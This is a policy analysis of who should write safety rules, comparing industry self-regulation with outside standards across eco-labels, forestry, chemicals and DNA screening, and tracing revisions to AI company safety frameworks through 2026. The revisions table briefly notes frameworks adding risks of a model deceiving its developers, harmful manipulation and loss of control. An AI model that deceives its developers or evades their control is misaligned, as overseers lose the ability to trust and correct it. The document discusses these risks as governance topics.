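| Companies publish assessments or audits | 38% | 36% | 24% |

Industry labels had the lowest share on five of the seven rules. Independent labels led them by 14 to 24 percentage points on impact assessment, improvement, audits and certification, gaps that chance would not easily produce. The gaps on correcting failures and publishing reports could be due to chance.

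Darnall and colleagues rank independent sponsors first, governments second and industry last, and describe government labels as closer to industry's than to independent ones. But in a simple average of the seven rows, government labels score 64%, close to independent labels at 66% and well above industry labels at 54%.

Industry labels are the most likely to collect performance data from companies, but this is weaker evidence of strictness than it seems, because they are also the least likely to assess the label's impact. Collecting figures is easy for a sponsor and embarrasses nobody if the figures are never published. AI companies' frameworks show a similar pattern, with clear procedures for releasing a model and very little independent checking.

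The survey recorded only whether a rule existed, so a label that requires a 1% cut in energy use counts the same as one that requires 50%. Managers described their own labels, and only 189 of the 352 eligible labels had complete answers. Industry labels made up 30% of the wider group but 22% of the sample. Darnall and colleagues suspect that industry sponsors with weak rules were less likely to respond, in which case the true gap would be larger. That is plausible, but they had no data on the missing labels' rules to test it.

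A label's sponsor also doesn't reliably predict how strict the label is. About half of the industry labels require third-party audits, and more than a third of the independent ones don't.

### Why the sponsor affects the standard

In *Competing Environmental Labels*, Fischer and Lyon use an economic model to explain why a trade association and an environmental group would choose different standards, and to examine what happens when both offer a label. They assume that labels are honest and customers understand them, so any harm in the model doesn't come from cheating or confusion.

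Each company can improve its product by an amount *s*. This costs it *θs*, where *θ* is low for companies that can improve cheaply and high for the rest. Customers will pay a price *p(s)*, which rises with *s*, though each further improvement adds less to the price. They can't see *s* for themselves, so a company gains nothing from improving unless a label vouches for it. If there is one label with standard *s*, a company joins when

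*p(s) − θs > p(0)*,

where *p(0)* is the price of an unlabelled product. A stricter standard raises the price but raises costs by more for the companies that were only just willing to join, so those companies leave.

The trade association wants the highest total profit for the industry. It tightens the standard until the rise in price just covers the added cost for the average labelled company. The environmental group wants the greatest total improvement, which is the standard multiplied by the share of companies that meet it. It doesn't mind if a tighter standard cuts profits, so it keeps tightening until the improvement lost from companies that leave equals the improvement gained from those that stay. Fischer and Lyon prove that, for most familiar ways costs might vary, the group acting alone sets a stricter standard than the association acting alone.

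In their worked example, the price is *ln(1 + s)* and costs are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1.

| | Standard | Share of companies | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental group's label alone | 9.00 | 15.6% | 1.40 |
| Industry label alone | 2.16 | 43.2% | 0.94 |
| Both labels: environmental group's | 9.00 | 8.4% | 0.76 |
| Both labels: industry's | 1.53 | 42.3% | 0.65 |

When both labels exist, each company picks the more profitable one. A company with a cost of 0.15 makes a profit of 0.95 from the strict label and 0.70 from the industry label, so it meets the strict standard. At a cost of 0.2, the profits are 0.50 and 0.62, so the company chooses the industry label. Without that option, it would have met the strict standard, which requires much more. A company with a cost of 0.5 would have ignored the strict label, but it joins the industry one and improves a little. A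 company with a cost of 0.8 adopts neither.

In this example the gains and losses cancel exactly, so two labels do as much good as the strict label alone. Fischer and Lyon then ran simulations with other patterns of cost and price. The two labels together did less good than the strict one alone when most companies had similar costs, or when all but a few could improve cheaply. The strict label would have attracted many of those companies by itself, but the industry label gave them an easier option. In one simulation, where customers paid mostly for the first small improvement, adding the industry label cut the strict label's share from 80% of companies to 20%.

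Having two labels helped the environment more when only a few companies could improve cheaply. The strict label would never have attracted the others, so the industry label mainly added companies that would otherwise have done nothing. Total industry profits rose in every simulation, so trade associations have a reason to start a label whether or not it helps the environment.

The White House Accord could serve as the industry label alongside the EU code. So far it has not drawn companies away from the code, which Meta had already refused to sign. The model also assumes that customers pay more for a better product, and it isn't clear that AI customers pay more for stricter safety rules. The warning would apply if a company left the code and offered its signature on the Accord instead.

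### Two labels for wood

Forestry has had competing standards from outsiders and industry for three decades. Greenpeace, the World Wildlife Fund and other groups started the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, after governments failed to agree on a forest convention at the Rio Earth Summit. A year later, the industry's trade body, the American Forest and Paper Association, created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which gave its members more flexibility. In 2005 a group of NGOs called SFI a "greenwashing effort" in a full-page *New York Times* advertisement and compared it to a fox guarding a henhouse.

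SFI now belongs to the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), an umbrella body for national forest labels. According to 2012 figures cited by Fischer and Lyon, FSC covered 143 million hectares and the PEFC labels, including SFI, covered 232 million. By the mid-2020s, FSC reported about 160 million hectares and PEFC nearly 300 million, although many forests hold both certificates. The less demanding labels cover more land, as one would expect from the model.

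The model fits the history of SFI's rules less well. In all of Fischer and Lyon's simulations, the industry loosened its standard when it had a stricter rival. At first, companies in SFI reported on themselves, but SFI later introduced outside audits and, in 2007, separated from the trade association. The sociologist Christine Overdevest argues in *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes* (2010) that repeated comparisons with FSC pushed SFI to tighten its rules.

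Fischer and Lyon acknowledge that their model leaves out campaigns against the industry label. If campaigners tell buyers where a label falls short, a weak standard stops being profitable. SaferAI's scores and the Future of Life Institute's grades could make weak AI company frameworks unprofitable in the same way. But no AI developer has yet lost as much business over a C grade as a timber company can lose when a large retailer rejects its label.

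### The disinformation code before and after

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation shows what happened when outsiders gained influence over a text that companies had written. In 2018 the European Commission asked the industry for a code on false and misleading content online. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations produced one that autumn. A panel of broadcasters, publishers, consumer groups, fact-checkers and academics could comment on the text but not change it. The panel concluded that it had no meaningful commitments, measurable objectives or means of enforcement.

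The Commission made a similar but milder criticism in its 2020 assessment, after the first year. It complained that the companies defined key terms differently and reported figures that nobody could compare. For example, one company might report how many fake accounts it had removed worldwide, while another might describe its policy and give no numbers for Europe.

In May 2021 the Commission published guidance on what a better code should contain. The companies then wrote a new version with fact-checkers, researchers and campaign groups, and published it in June 2022. It has 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures. The largest platforms agreed to report every six months, on a common form, with separate figures for each EU country. They also agreed to work with fact-checkers across the EU and pay them fairly. Under the 2018 code, each company had agreed only to report yearly on its own work.

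The new code is clearly stricter on scope, precision and checking. It is harder to say whether this is because of who wrote it, since the law changed at about the same time. In April 2022, two months before the companies signed, EU legislators agreed on the Digital Services Act. It lets the Commission fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide revenue if they fail to deal with serious risks, and following a recognised code can help a platform show that it has dealt with them. The companies were also still among the drafters in 2022. Like the Australian associations that improved their drafts after a regulator had refused earlier ones, they may have offered more because they expected something worse if they did not.

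The stricter text also doesn't bind every signatory equally, because each company chooses which of the 44 commitments to accept. A company that leaves out the expensive ones may have little to do. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would drop its commitments on fact-checking before the code gained formal status under the Act that July.

### When companies asked for more than the government

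The best-known counter-example comes from companies that make DNA to order. A researcher submits a genetic sequence online and receives the DNA by post. Someone could use this service to obtain parts of a dangerous virus, so the companies check orders against the sequences of known pathogens.

In November 2009, five large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and published a voluntary common protocol for these checks. They said they had about 80% of the world's capacity to make genes. The US Department of Health and Human Services published draft guidance, also voluntary, the same month and a final version in October 2010.

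| | Companies' protocol, 2009 | US guidance, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to check | Every synthetic gene | Double-stranded DNA of at least 200 base pairs |
| Organisms to look for | Those on the US, Australia Group and other national lists | Those on the US list of "select agents", plus the export control list for foreign customers |
| How long to keep records | Eight years | Eight years |

The companies did ask for more than the government, but the difference is smaller than it sounds. Most genes are longer than 200 base pairs, so the first row matters little. The main difference is in the list of organisms. The Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls, lists the yellow fever virus, while the US select agent list doesn't. If a laboratory in Ohio ordered a yellow fever gene, the companies' protocol would flag the order, but the government's minimum would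 not.

Officials chose the shorter list because US law already restricted who could possess select agents, so the list had a legal basis and every supplier could look it up. The department accepted that other sequences might be dangerous but said that no complete list of them existed, and it left companies free to check for more. It was also writing for every supplier, including small ones, while the consortium was writing for five large companies that already screened orders.

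The companies' reasons are more surprising, since they could have chosen a cheaper rule. In *Self-Governance in Science* (2017), Stephen Maurer describes how they nearly did. In 2008 a group of mostly German firms began work on a code under which a human expert would examine any suspicious order. In 2009 two larger competitors, DNA2.0 and GeneArt, proposed automatically comparing orders with a fixed list, which would have needed much less expert time. After critics attacked the idea, both companies joined the consortium, and its protocol kept the human expert.

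Maurer credits large customers with much of the stricter approach's success. Drug companies bought a lot of synthetic DNA and didn't want a scandal involving one of their suppliers. A typical gene also cost hundreds of dollars at the time, so a few minutes of an expert's attention added little to the price. And an attack with made-to-order DNA could have led governments to restrict the whole trade, including careful companies.

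The conditions that favored DNA screening are unusual. The suppliers' biggest customers wanted it, it cost little, and it rarely stopped a legitimate sale. A frontier AI developer that promises longer testing, by contrast, may have to delay its main product while a competitor releases one. Some AI safeguards are closer to DNA screening. One example is checking the identity of customers who want a model's most dangerous biological capabilities. Companies are more likely to write strict rules for themselves about safeguards like this than about when to stop training a model.

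The companies' lead over the government didn't last. In October 2023 the department's new guidance extended the checks to RNA and single-stranded DNA. It also asked suppliers to start checking by October 2026 for dangerous sequences as short as 50 units, because a buyer could join short pieces together. The consortium didn't update its own protocol until September 2024.

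## Which rules firms adopt and obey

A strict rule does little or no good if firms refuse to adopt it, or adopt it without changing what they do. People who want firms to write the rules argue that firms are more likely to follow a rule they helped write. This is hard to test with records of past rules, because the firms that help write a rule often already planned to follow it. A field experiment in Vietnam avoided this problem by randomly choosing which firms had a say.

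### An invitation to comment

In 2014, Vietnam's labour ministry was drafting a rule to protect workers who handle dangerous chemicals. The rule covered matters such as where to store chemicals that react with each other and how close to a storehouse anyone could weld. For *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, Malesky and Taussig recruited 1,200 firms in and around Hanoi that worked with such chemicals, most of them small. They worked with the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a business association partly funded by the government. They randomly assigned each firm to a group, which determined what interviewers did when they visited it.

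| Group | Firms | What happened at the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 388 | The firm watched a video about the chamber's general work on draft rules |
| Information | 295 | The firm received the draft and watched a video explaining 11 of its clauses |
| Comment | 517 | The same, and the interviewer asked what the firm thought of each clause and how to improve it |

The information group was included to test whether firms in the comment group later behaved better only because they had seen the rule early. If so, firms in the information group should have improved as well.

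About a year later, experienced safety auditors offered the firms free advice on the final rule and asked to see their factory floors. By then about 30% of each group had closed, moved or dropped out, which left 830 firms. The last column below gives the effect of being asked to comment, adjusted for factors such as firm size, industry and location.

| Outcome | Placebo | Information | Comment | Effect |
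|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of firms saying officials understood their business well enough to regulate it | 17 points (both groups together) | | 24 points | 7 points |
| Firms that let the auditor in | 60% | 58% | 66% | 9 points |
| Average share of relevant clauses obeyed | 36% | 35% | 40% | 5.5 points |

Showing firms the rule early made no clear difference to whether they obeyed it or let the auditor in. Asking firms for their opinion improved all three outcomes.

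The third result is less solid than the second. Auditors couldn't inspect firms that kept them out, so Malesky and Taussig counted each of those firms as breaking every clause. Dividing the bottom row of the table by the row above it gives about 60% for every group. Firms that let auditors in therefore obeyed about as many clauses whether or not anyone had asked for their opinion, and most of the measured gain in compliance comes from more firms letting auditors in. In Malesky and Taussig's own check, the effect on compliance is statistically clear only if the firms that refused entry obeyed less than about a third of the clauses, and it vanishes if they obeyed 60%. A firm that turns away a free safety adviser probably has something to hide, so some of the gain is likely to be real, but the best-supported finding is that firms cooperated more with inspection.

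Whether the ministry took a firm's advice hardly mattered. Only 28% of the firms in the comment group said anything specific enough to act on, and only three clauses changed because of firms' comments. When Malesky and Taussig left out the firms with useful comments, along with similar firms in the other groups, the effects didn't shrink. The draft banned welding within 20 metres of a storehouse, and one firm wanted a shorter distance where a wall stood in between. The ministry's committee went further and cut the distance to 15 metres with or without a wall, according to the appendix to *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*.

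A regulator can't rely on empty consultation for long, though. An earlier study by the same researchers, *The Danger of Not Listening to Firms* (2017), found that taking part raised compliance only if firms thought the government was responsive. Participants that thought it unresponsive complied less than firms that had never taken part. The two results are compatible because firms in the comment group seem to have felt heard, even though few of them had changed anything. Every firm in that group received a report on what the committee had changed, and 91% later said commenting had improved their opinion of the rule.

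### Commenting is not drafting

The Vietnamese firms only commented on the rule. The ministry drafted it, decided which comments to accept and issued the final text. *Participation and Regulatory Compliance Amongst Firms in Vietnam*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that supports such trials, overstates the firms' role by describing them as having "participated in the drafting". The experiment therefore can't show that firms obey rules they wrote themselves. If anything, it supports the EU code's method, in which outsiders wrote the drafts and companies commented.

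It also fits AI developers poorly in some respects. Chemical fires hurt the firm that causes them, and the owner of a small Vietnamese factory often works in the building. Malesky and Taussig warn that consultation might have less effect where the harm falls on people outside the firm, as most of the harm from a misused AI model would. The effect they found was also largest among small firms, which seldom have any influence on Vietnamese rules. Google and OpenAI have lobbied regulators for years, and one more invitation to comment is unlikely to change how these companies see regulators.

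Firms' comments can improve a rule or weaken it. For *How Do Firms Feel About Participation by Their Peers* (2019), Malesky and Taussig showed 121 managers in Ho Chi Minh City real changes to the chemical rule without saying who had suggested them. Managers were 21% more likely to approve of a change if it had come from other firms, mainly when the researchers had first asked them to think about workers' safety. When asked to think about profits instead, they showed no clear preference. This suggests that firms' practical knowledge improved some clauses. But the researchers also read the comments and found that small firms often asked for exemptions.

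### Rules that players chose

Laboratory experiments test more directly the claim that people obey rules they make themselves. For *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman had 276 students at Brown University play a game in pairs. If both players cooperated, each earned 50 points, and if neither did, each earned 40. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator earned 10. A player therefore earned more by defecting, whatever the other player did, and after ten rounds cooperation had fallen to about 7%.

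The students, in groups of four, then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator. The fine cut that player's 60 points to 48, so cooperating with a cooperator now earned more than defecting. The computer counted the votes in some groups and decided at random in others, so some groups played with a fine they had chosen and others with an identical fine that the computer had imposed.

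In the next round, 72% of students cooperated under a chosen fine and 50% under an imposed one. Part of that gap arises because groups that choose a fine contain more people who like fines. To remove this, Dal Bó and colleagues compared students who had voted the same way:

| | Fine chosen by the group | Fine imposed by the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for the fine | 82% cooperated | 58% cooperated |
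| Voted against it | 41% cooperated | 42% cooperated |

Choosing the rule by vote made a large difference to students who had wanted it, but at first it made no difference to those who had lost the vote. An AI company outvoted in its trade association might likewise feel no more bound by the association's rule than by a government's.

The fine also raised cooperation more than the vote did. The researchers calculated that the fine alone added 36 percentage points and that having chosen it added another 14. Nobody could avoid the fine, because the computer collected it. The students also chose a ready-made rule rather than drafting their own.

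The extra 14 points may depend on the kind of game. *The Democracy Effect* confirms the result in the 2010 data with a different method, but reports no such effect in a second experiment, where people did real work and their pay didn't depend on anyone else's effort. Choosing a rule may matter most when each player does better if the others follow it. Some AI safety promises are like this, since a developer that delays a release for extra tests loses less business if its rivals delay theirs too.

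### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried writing its own rules on a large scale. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, which every member had to adopt. Jennifer Nash points out that trade associations tend to impose environmental codes where the public thinks an industry can't control itself or is inherently unsafe, a description that now fits AI quite well.

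In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox describe how little the codes required of members. A member had to keep reducing its waste, but the code didn't say by how much, so a programme to use less office paper could count. Each company graded its own progress once a year, its chief executive signed the form, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the code.

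Economists would expect such a scheme to suffer from free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without paying for it. If the industry's reputation improves, every chemical company gains, including those that spent nothing on cleaner plants. Each company therefore does best if its competitors pay for the improvement. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry also often suffers when self-regulation fails. If outsiders can't tell good members from bad ones, a heavy polluter can join to improve its reputation, and any member can reduce its efforts once it has the logo.

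Other scholars thought that companies could regulate themselves without penalties. Executives might be ashamed to lag behind their peers, managers might come to value safety for its own sake, and engineers would swap useful methods at the association's meetings. If those scholars were right, members should have reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies.

King and Lenox tested this with the federal register of toxic releases, which Bennear later used to study state planning laws. They had records for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and the rest served as the comparison group. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those typical of plants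 of its size making similar products.

The companies that joined were larger and better known than the others, and they polluted more for their size and line of business. King and Lenox found no evidence that joining made them improve faster. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox's research found members had cut pollution significantly more slowly than the chemical industry as a whole.

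The study measured only toxic releases, but Responsible Care also covered emergency planning and transport, where it may have done more. The heavy polluters that joined may have been the companies least able to change. But dirty plants usually have the cheapest improvements still to make, which should have helped members catch up.

In Bennear's study, plants that were required by state law to plan did cut their releases by more than other plants. Like Responsible Care, those laws left the methods to the companies. The two studies cover different industries and partly different years, but the most obvious difference between the schemes is that a government required one of them. A regulator also backed INPO, the nuclear industry's own body.

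American competition law also often restricts how far rival companies may penalise one another, because a cartel could use the same penalties to keep prices up. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, has since required members to have outsiders certify their management systems. It still relies on members for performance figures, which it "cannot, and does not, independently verify", according to its *Protecting the Environment*. The White House Accord asks AI companies to hire outside auditors from the start, an improvement on the original Responsible Care, but it has no penalty either.

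### A professional code

An industry's code can fail for lack of penalties, but a professional body might still influence the people who do the work. The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, includes duties to avoid harm and respect privacy. Computing professionals wrote the code and it binds the society's members, so the profession is regulating itself, although from a software company's point of view the code was written by outsiders.

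In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work and asked what they would do. They told some participants to consider the ACM code and used the others as a control group. They observed no difference between the two groups' answers.

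With 168 participants, the study could have missed a small effect. Participants also risked nothing by their answers, whereas a developer at work may have to defy a manager. A code might help that developer by giving them something to cite, and a questionnaire wouldn't detect that. The study also didn't test the same text under another author's name, so it provides little evidence about authorship. The result is still evidence against the idea that showing engineers a well-written code is enough to change their decisions.

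### What AI companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, President Joe Biden's administration obtained and announced eight commitments from seven AI companies. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them, including tests by outside experts before release and protection for model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The text included no way for the government to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

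*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scores the 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% |
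| Reporting what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Testing models by trying to make them misbehave | 35% |
| Using AI for problems such as climate change and cancer | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

Companies scored best on promises that required little of them. Half of the 16 made no audio or image models but still got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. But only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

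The study gives two figures for the low score on protecting weights: 23%, and 17% in its summary. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company that scores zero in the text and full marks in the table. On either figure, most companies had published nothing to show that they kept this promise.

A company may keep a commitment without disclosing how. For example, it may guard its model weights well but keep its methods secret because the details could help a thief. The scores therefore probably understate what companies did. They may still overstate what the commitments achieved, because Wang and colleagues had no record of what each company was doing before it signed. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. The researchers suspect that the first seven already worked in ways that fitted the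 commitments.

The commitments of May 2024 were narrower and easier to check. At the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, so anyone could look at a company's website to see whether it had kept its promise. Four more companies joined later. When SaferAI scored the published frameworks in 2025, there were 12, so eight of the 20 companies had not kept the promise. xAI had only a draft ready for Paris.

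Two of the missing companies, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu), still had no framework in July 2026, more than two years after Seoul. By then SB 53 and the EU code also called for frameworks, so a company that published its first one in 2026 may have been obeying a law or a later agreement. The record up to the end of 2025 is therefore better evidence of the voluntary promise's own effect.

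### When a mild rule does more good

A rule's effect depends on how many firms adopt it, how far they comply and how much it requires. As a rough guide, these multiply:

*effect = share adopting × compliance × strictness*

Strictness here means how much a rule reduces risk at a firm that fully obeys it, compared with what the firm would have done anyway. If all firms start with equal risk, the rule's effect is the reduction in the whole industry's risk. The numbers below are invented.

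| Rule | Share adopting | Compliance | Strictness | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild industry rule | 90% | 80% | 10% | 7.2% |
| Strict outside rule | 30% | 60% | 50% | 9.0% |
| Strict outside rule, fewer adopters | 20% | 60% | 50% | 6.0% |
| Strict outside rule, careful adopters | 30% | 60% | 25% | 4.5% |
| Strict outside rule, made law | 100% | 60% | 50% | 30.0% |

The strict rule in the second row does more good than the industry's rule, even though most firms reject it and those that adopt it comply less. It requires five times as much, so it does more good unless its adoption rate multiplied by its compliance rate is less than a fifth of the same product for the industry's rule. At 60% compliance, the two rules do equal good when 24% of firms adopt the strict one. Below that, as in the third row, the industry's rule does more.

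Among forest labels, for example, the less demanding PEFC covers slightly less than twice as much land as FSC. If forest owners comply equally well with both, FSC does more good as long as it demands at least twice as much as PEFC.

The fourth row assumes that only careful firms join, and that they already did half of what the strict rule requires. The strict rule then changes their conduct half as much, and the mild rule has the larger effect even though 30% of firms have adopted the strict one. Something like this may have happened with the White House commitments, if the early signatories were already doing what they committed to. The industry's rule also has less effect if nobody checks compliance. If compliance drops from 80% to 20%, as it might in a scheme like the original Responsible Care, the rule's effect falls from 7.2% to 1.8%.

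AI companies also don't create equal amounts of risk, so counting adopters can be misleading. If the 30% of firms that adopt the strict rule build the most dangerous models and create 70% of the risk, the rule's effect rises from 9% to 21%. The signatures of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic therefore matter much more to the EU code than those of a dozen small developers, and Meta's refusal weakens it more than a small developer's would.

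Turning the strict rule into law has the largest effect in the table because firms can no longer choose whether to adopt it. Even if compliance fell to 15%, the law would cut risk by 7.5%, slightly more than the industry's rule would with voluntary adoption. But a legislature would first have to pass the strict rule at full strength, which California's did not do with SB 53.

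## Which rules keep up with the technology

Gary Marchant calls the tendency of technology to change faster than law the "pacing problem". Legislators write statutes for existing technology, and legislatures, agencies and courts take years to update those statutes. Marchant proposes soft law as at least part of the answer, because an organisation can adopt or revise it without waiting for a parliament.

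A company that can add a safeguard in a month can also remove one in a month. Whether soft law solves the pacing problem therefore depends on whether revisions strengthen or weaken the rules, as well as on how quickly they happen.

### Thirteen revisions

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first safety frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024. The table lists what they have changed since, with dates from the companies' own version lists and announcements. The last column is a judgement, and the companies would dispute some of it.

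| Date | Document | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; allows six months between full tests instead of three; replaces detailed safeguards with general standards | Mixed |
| February 4, 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Adds the risk that a model deceives its developers | Stricter |
| March 31, 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
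| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Stops tracking persuasion; lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a risky model | Mostly looser |
| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Removes more kinds of insider from the threats its security must withstand | Looser |
| September 22, 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Adds harmful manipulation | Stricter |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Drops the unconditional promise on risk; adds Risk Reports and public safety goals | Mixed |
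| April 2, 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Explains what "doubling the rate of progress" means | Clearer |
| April 17, 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Raises the security standard; adds capability levels | Stricter |
| April 29, 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Lets its trust request outside reviews | Stricter |
| May 26, 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Unclear |
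| May 28, 2026 | OpenAI's framework for SB 53 and the EU code | Adds manipulation and a fuller treatment of loss of control | Stricter |
| July 8, 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Requires disclosure of every redaction; narrows the research threshold; shows the full report to fewer staff | Mixed |

Five of the 13 revisions mainly tightened the rules and two mainly loosened them. The count is a poor measure of the overall effect, because removing one promise can matter more than adding several reporting duties.

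Anthropic's first revision shows how hard it can be to judge a company's reasons. Anthropic disclosed on its page of policy updates that its latest tests had finished three days after the three-month limit. Version 2.0 then doubled the limit to six months. Anthropic explained that the short deadline had made its teams test often when they should have been improving their methods. That is plausible, but a company that found the deadline inconvenient could have given the same explanation.

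Version 2.2 raises a similar doubt. It no longer required Anthropic's security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. The company called the revision minor and argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, so theft by a few employees hardly affected the risk. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard.

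The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), makes a less visible change by narrowing the threshold for automating AI research. If AI tools greatly sped up research but other causes slowed it down, so that the overall pace of progress stayed the same, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. The company wants the threshold to capture runaway acceleration and admits that it has been hard to define. But crossing the threshold is also one of two conditions that together make an outside review compulsory, so the narrower definition makes that review less likely.

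OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on manipulation. OpenAI's first framework covered a model's power to persuade people. In April 2025 the company dropped the category and said it would deal with the problem through its terms of service, for example by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying (Fortune, 2025). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument for dropping it "entirely unpersuasive" and quoted an assessment by OpenAI's own model o3, which recommended bringing persuasion back at least as a subject for research. Five months after OpenAI dropped the category, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covers (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

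OpenAI had removed manipulation from its own rules, but restored it in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet SB 53 and the EU code. The code names harmful manipulation as one of four compulsory risks. OpenAI still describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, but the code led the company to restore the risk, even though outsiders drafted the code and it is updated more slowly than OpenAI's own rules.

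Critics of Google DeepMind have objected less to the direction of its safety rules than to who makes the decisions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes the new capability levels and the higher security standard, which covers insider threats and well-funded non-state groups. But it calls the new section on governance thin and finds that the framework still relies on the company's judgement.

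### If a rival relaxes

The most important loosening concerned competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones and so created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act.

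Version 3.0 went further by separating what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company describes a collective action problem in which, if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, but it gave up the promise because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

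Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The other is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic has yet to match them. Anthropic does not promise a delay in a close race where some developers are careless, which is the situation that worries critics most, but it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

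OpenAI's clause is more limited. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind warns more vaguely that its use of the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures.

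Each clause is defensible by itself, since one company's sacrifice may achieve little if others take its place. Together, though, the clauses can lead companies to weaken their commitments one after another. Suppose three developers each test new models for eight weeks, and a fourth cuts its tests to two weeks. One of the three could cut to three weeks and still claim to be more careful than the fourth. The other two could then cite both competitors to justify shortening their own tests. GovAI credits Anthropic with honesty about the limits of what one company can promise, but worries that others will weaken their own commitments in response.

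### Who can change a rule

Company frameworks change quickly because few people have to agree. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, executives and several named officers can propose changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The legal department runs the process, and a board committee oversees important changes.

| Rule | Who can start a change | Who must agree | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
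| Anthropic's policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, after consulting the trust | As little as 27 days between versions |
| EU code | AI Office can encourage a review | No fixed drafting procedure; the Commission and AI Board assess the result | First version took a year from the call for drafters to approval |
| European standard | National standards bodies, or the Commission by request | National bodies vote; the Commission must cite the new text before it has full legal effect | About three years for a new standard; review at least every five years |
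| EU statute | Commission | European Parliament and Council | AI Act: 39 months from proposal to entry into force |
| California statute | A state legislator | Both houses and the governor | SB 53: under nine months from introduction to signature |

Legislatures can sometimes change statutes quickly. The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act, but it postponed the Act's high-risk duties only about eight months after the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Legislators had to settle little more than the dates for that part of the law, whereas they had to agree on everything in the original Act. Still, the fastest major change to the Act so far has relaxed it, so public law, too, can change quickly without becoming stricter.

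Legislators can also make parts of a statute easier to change. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs to the most capable class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can change that figure without a new statute, unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature still has to pass any update.

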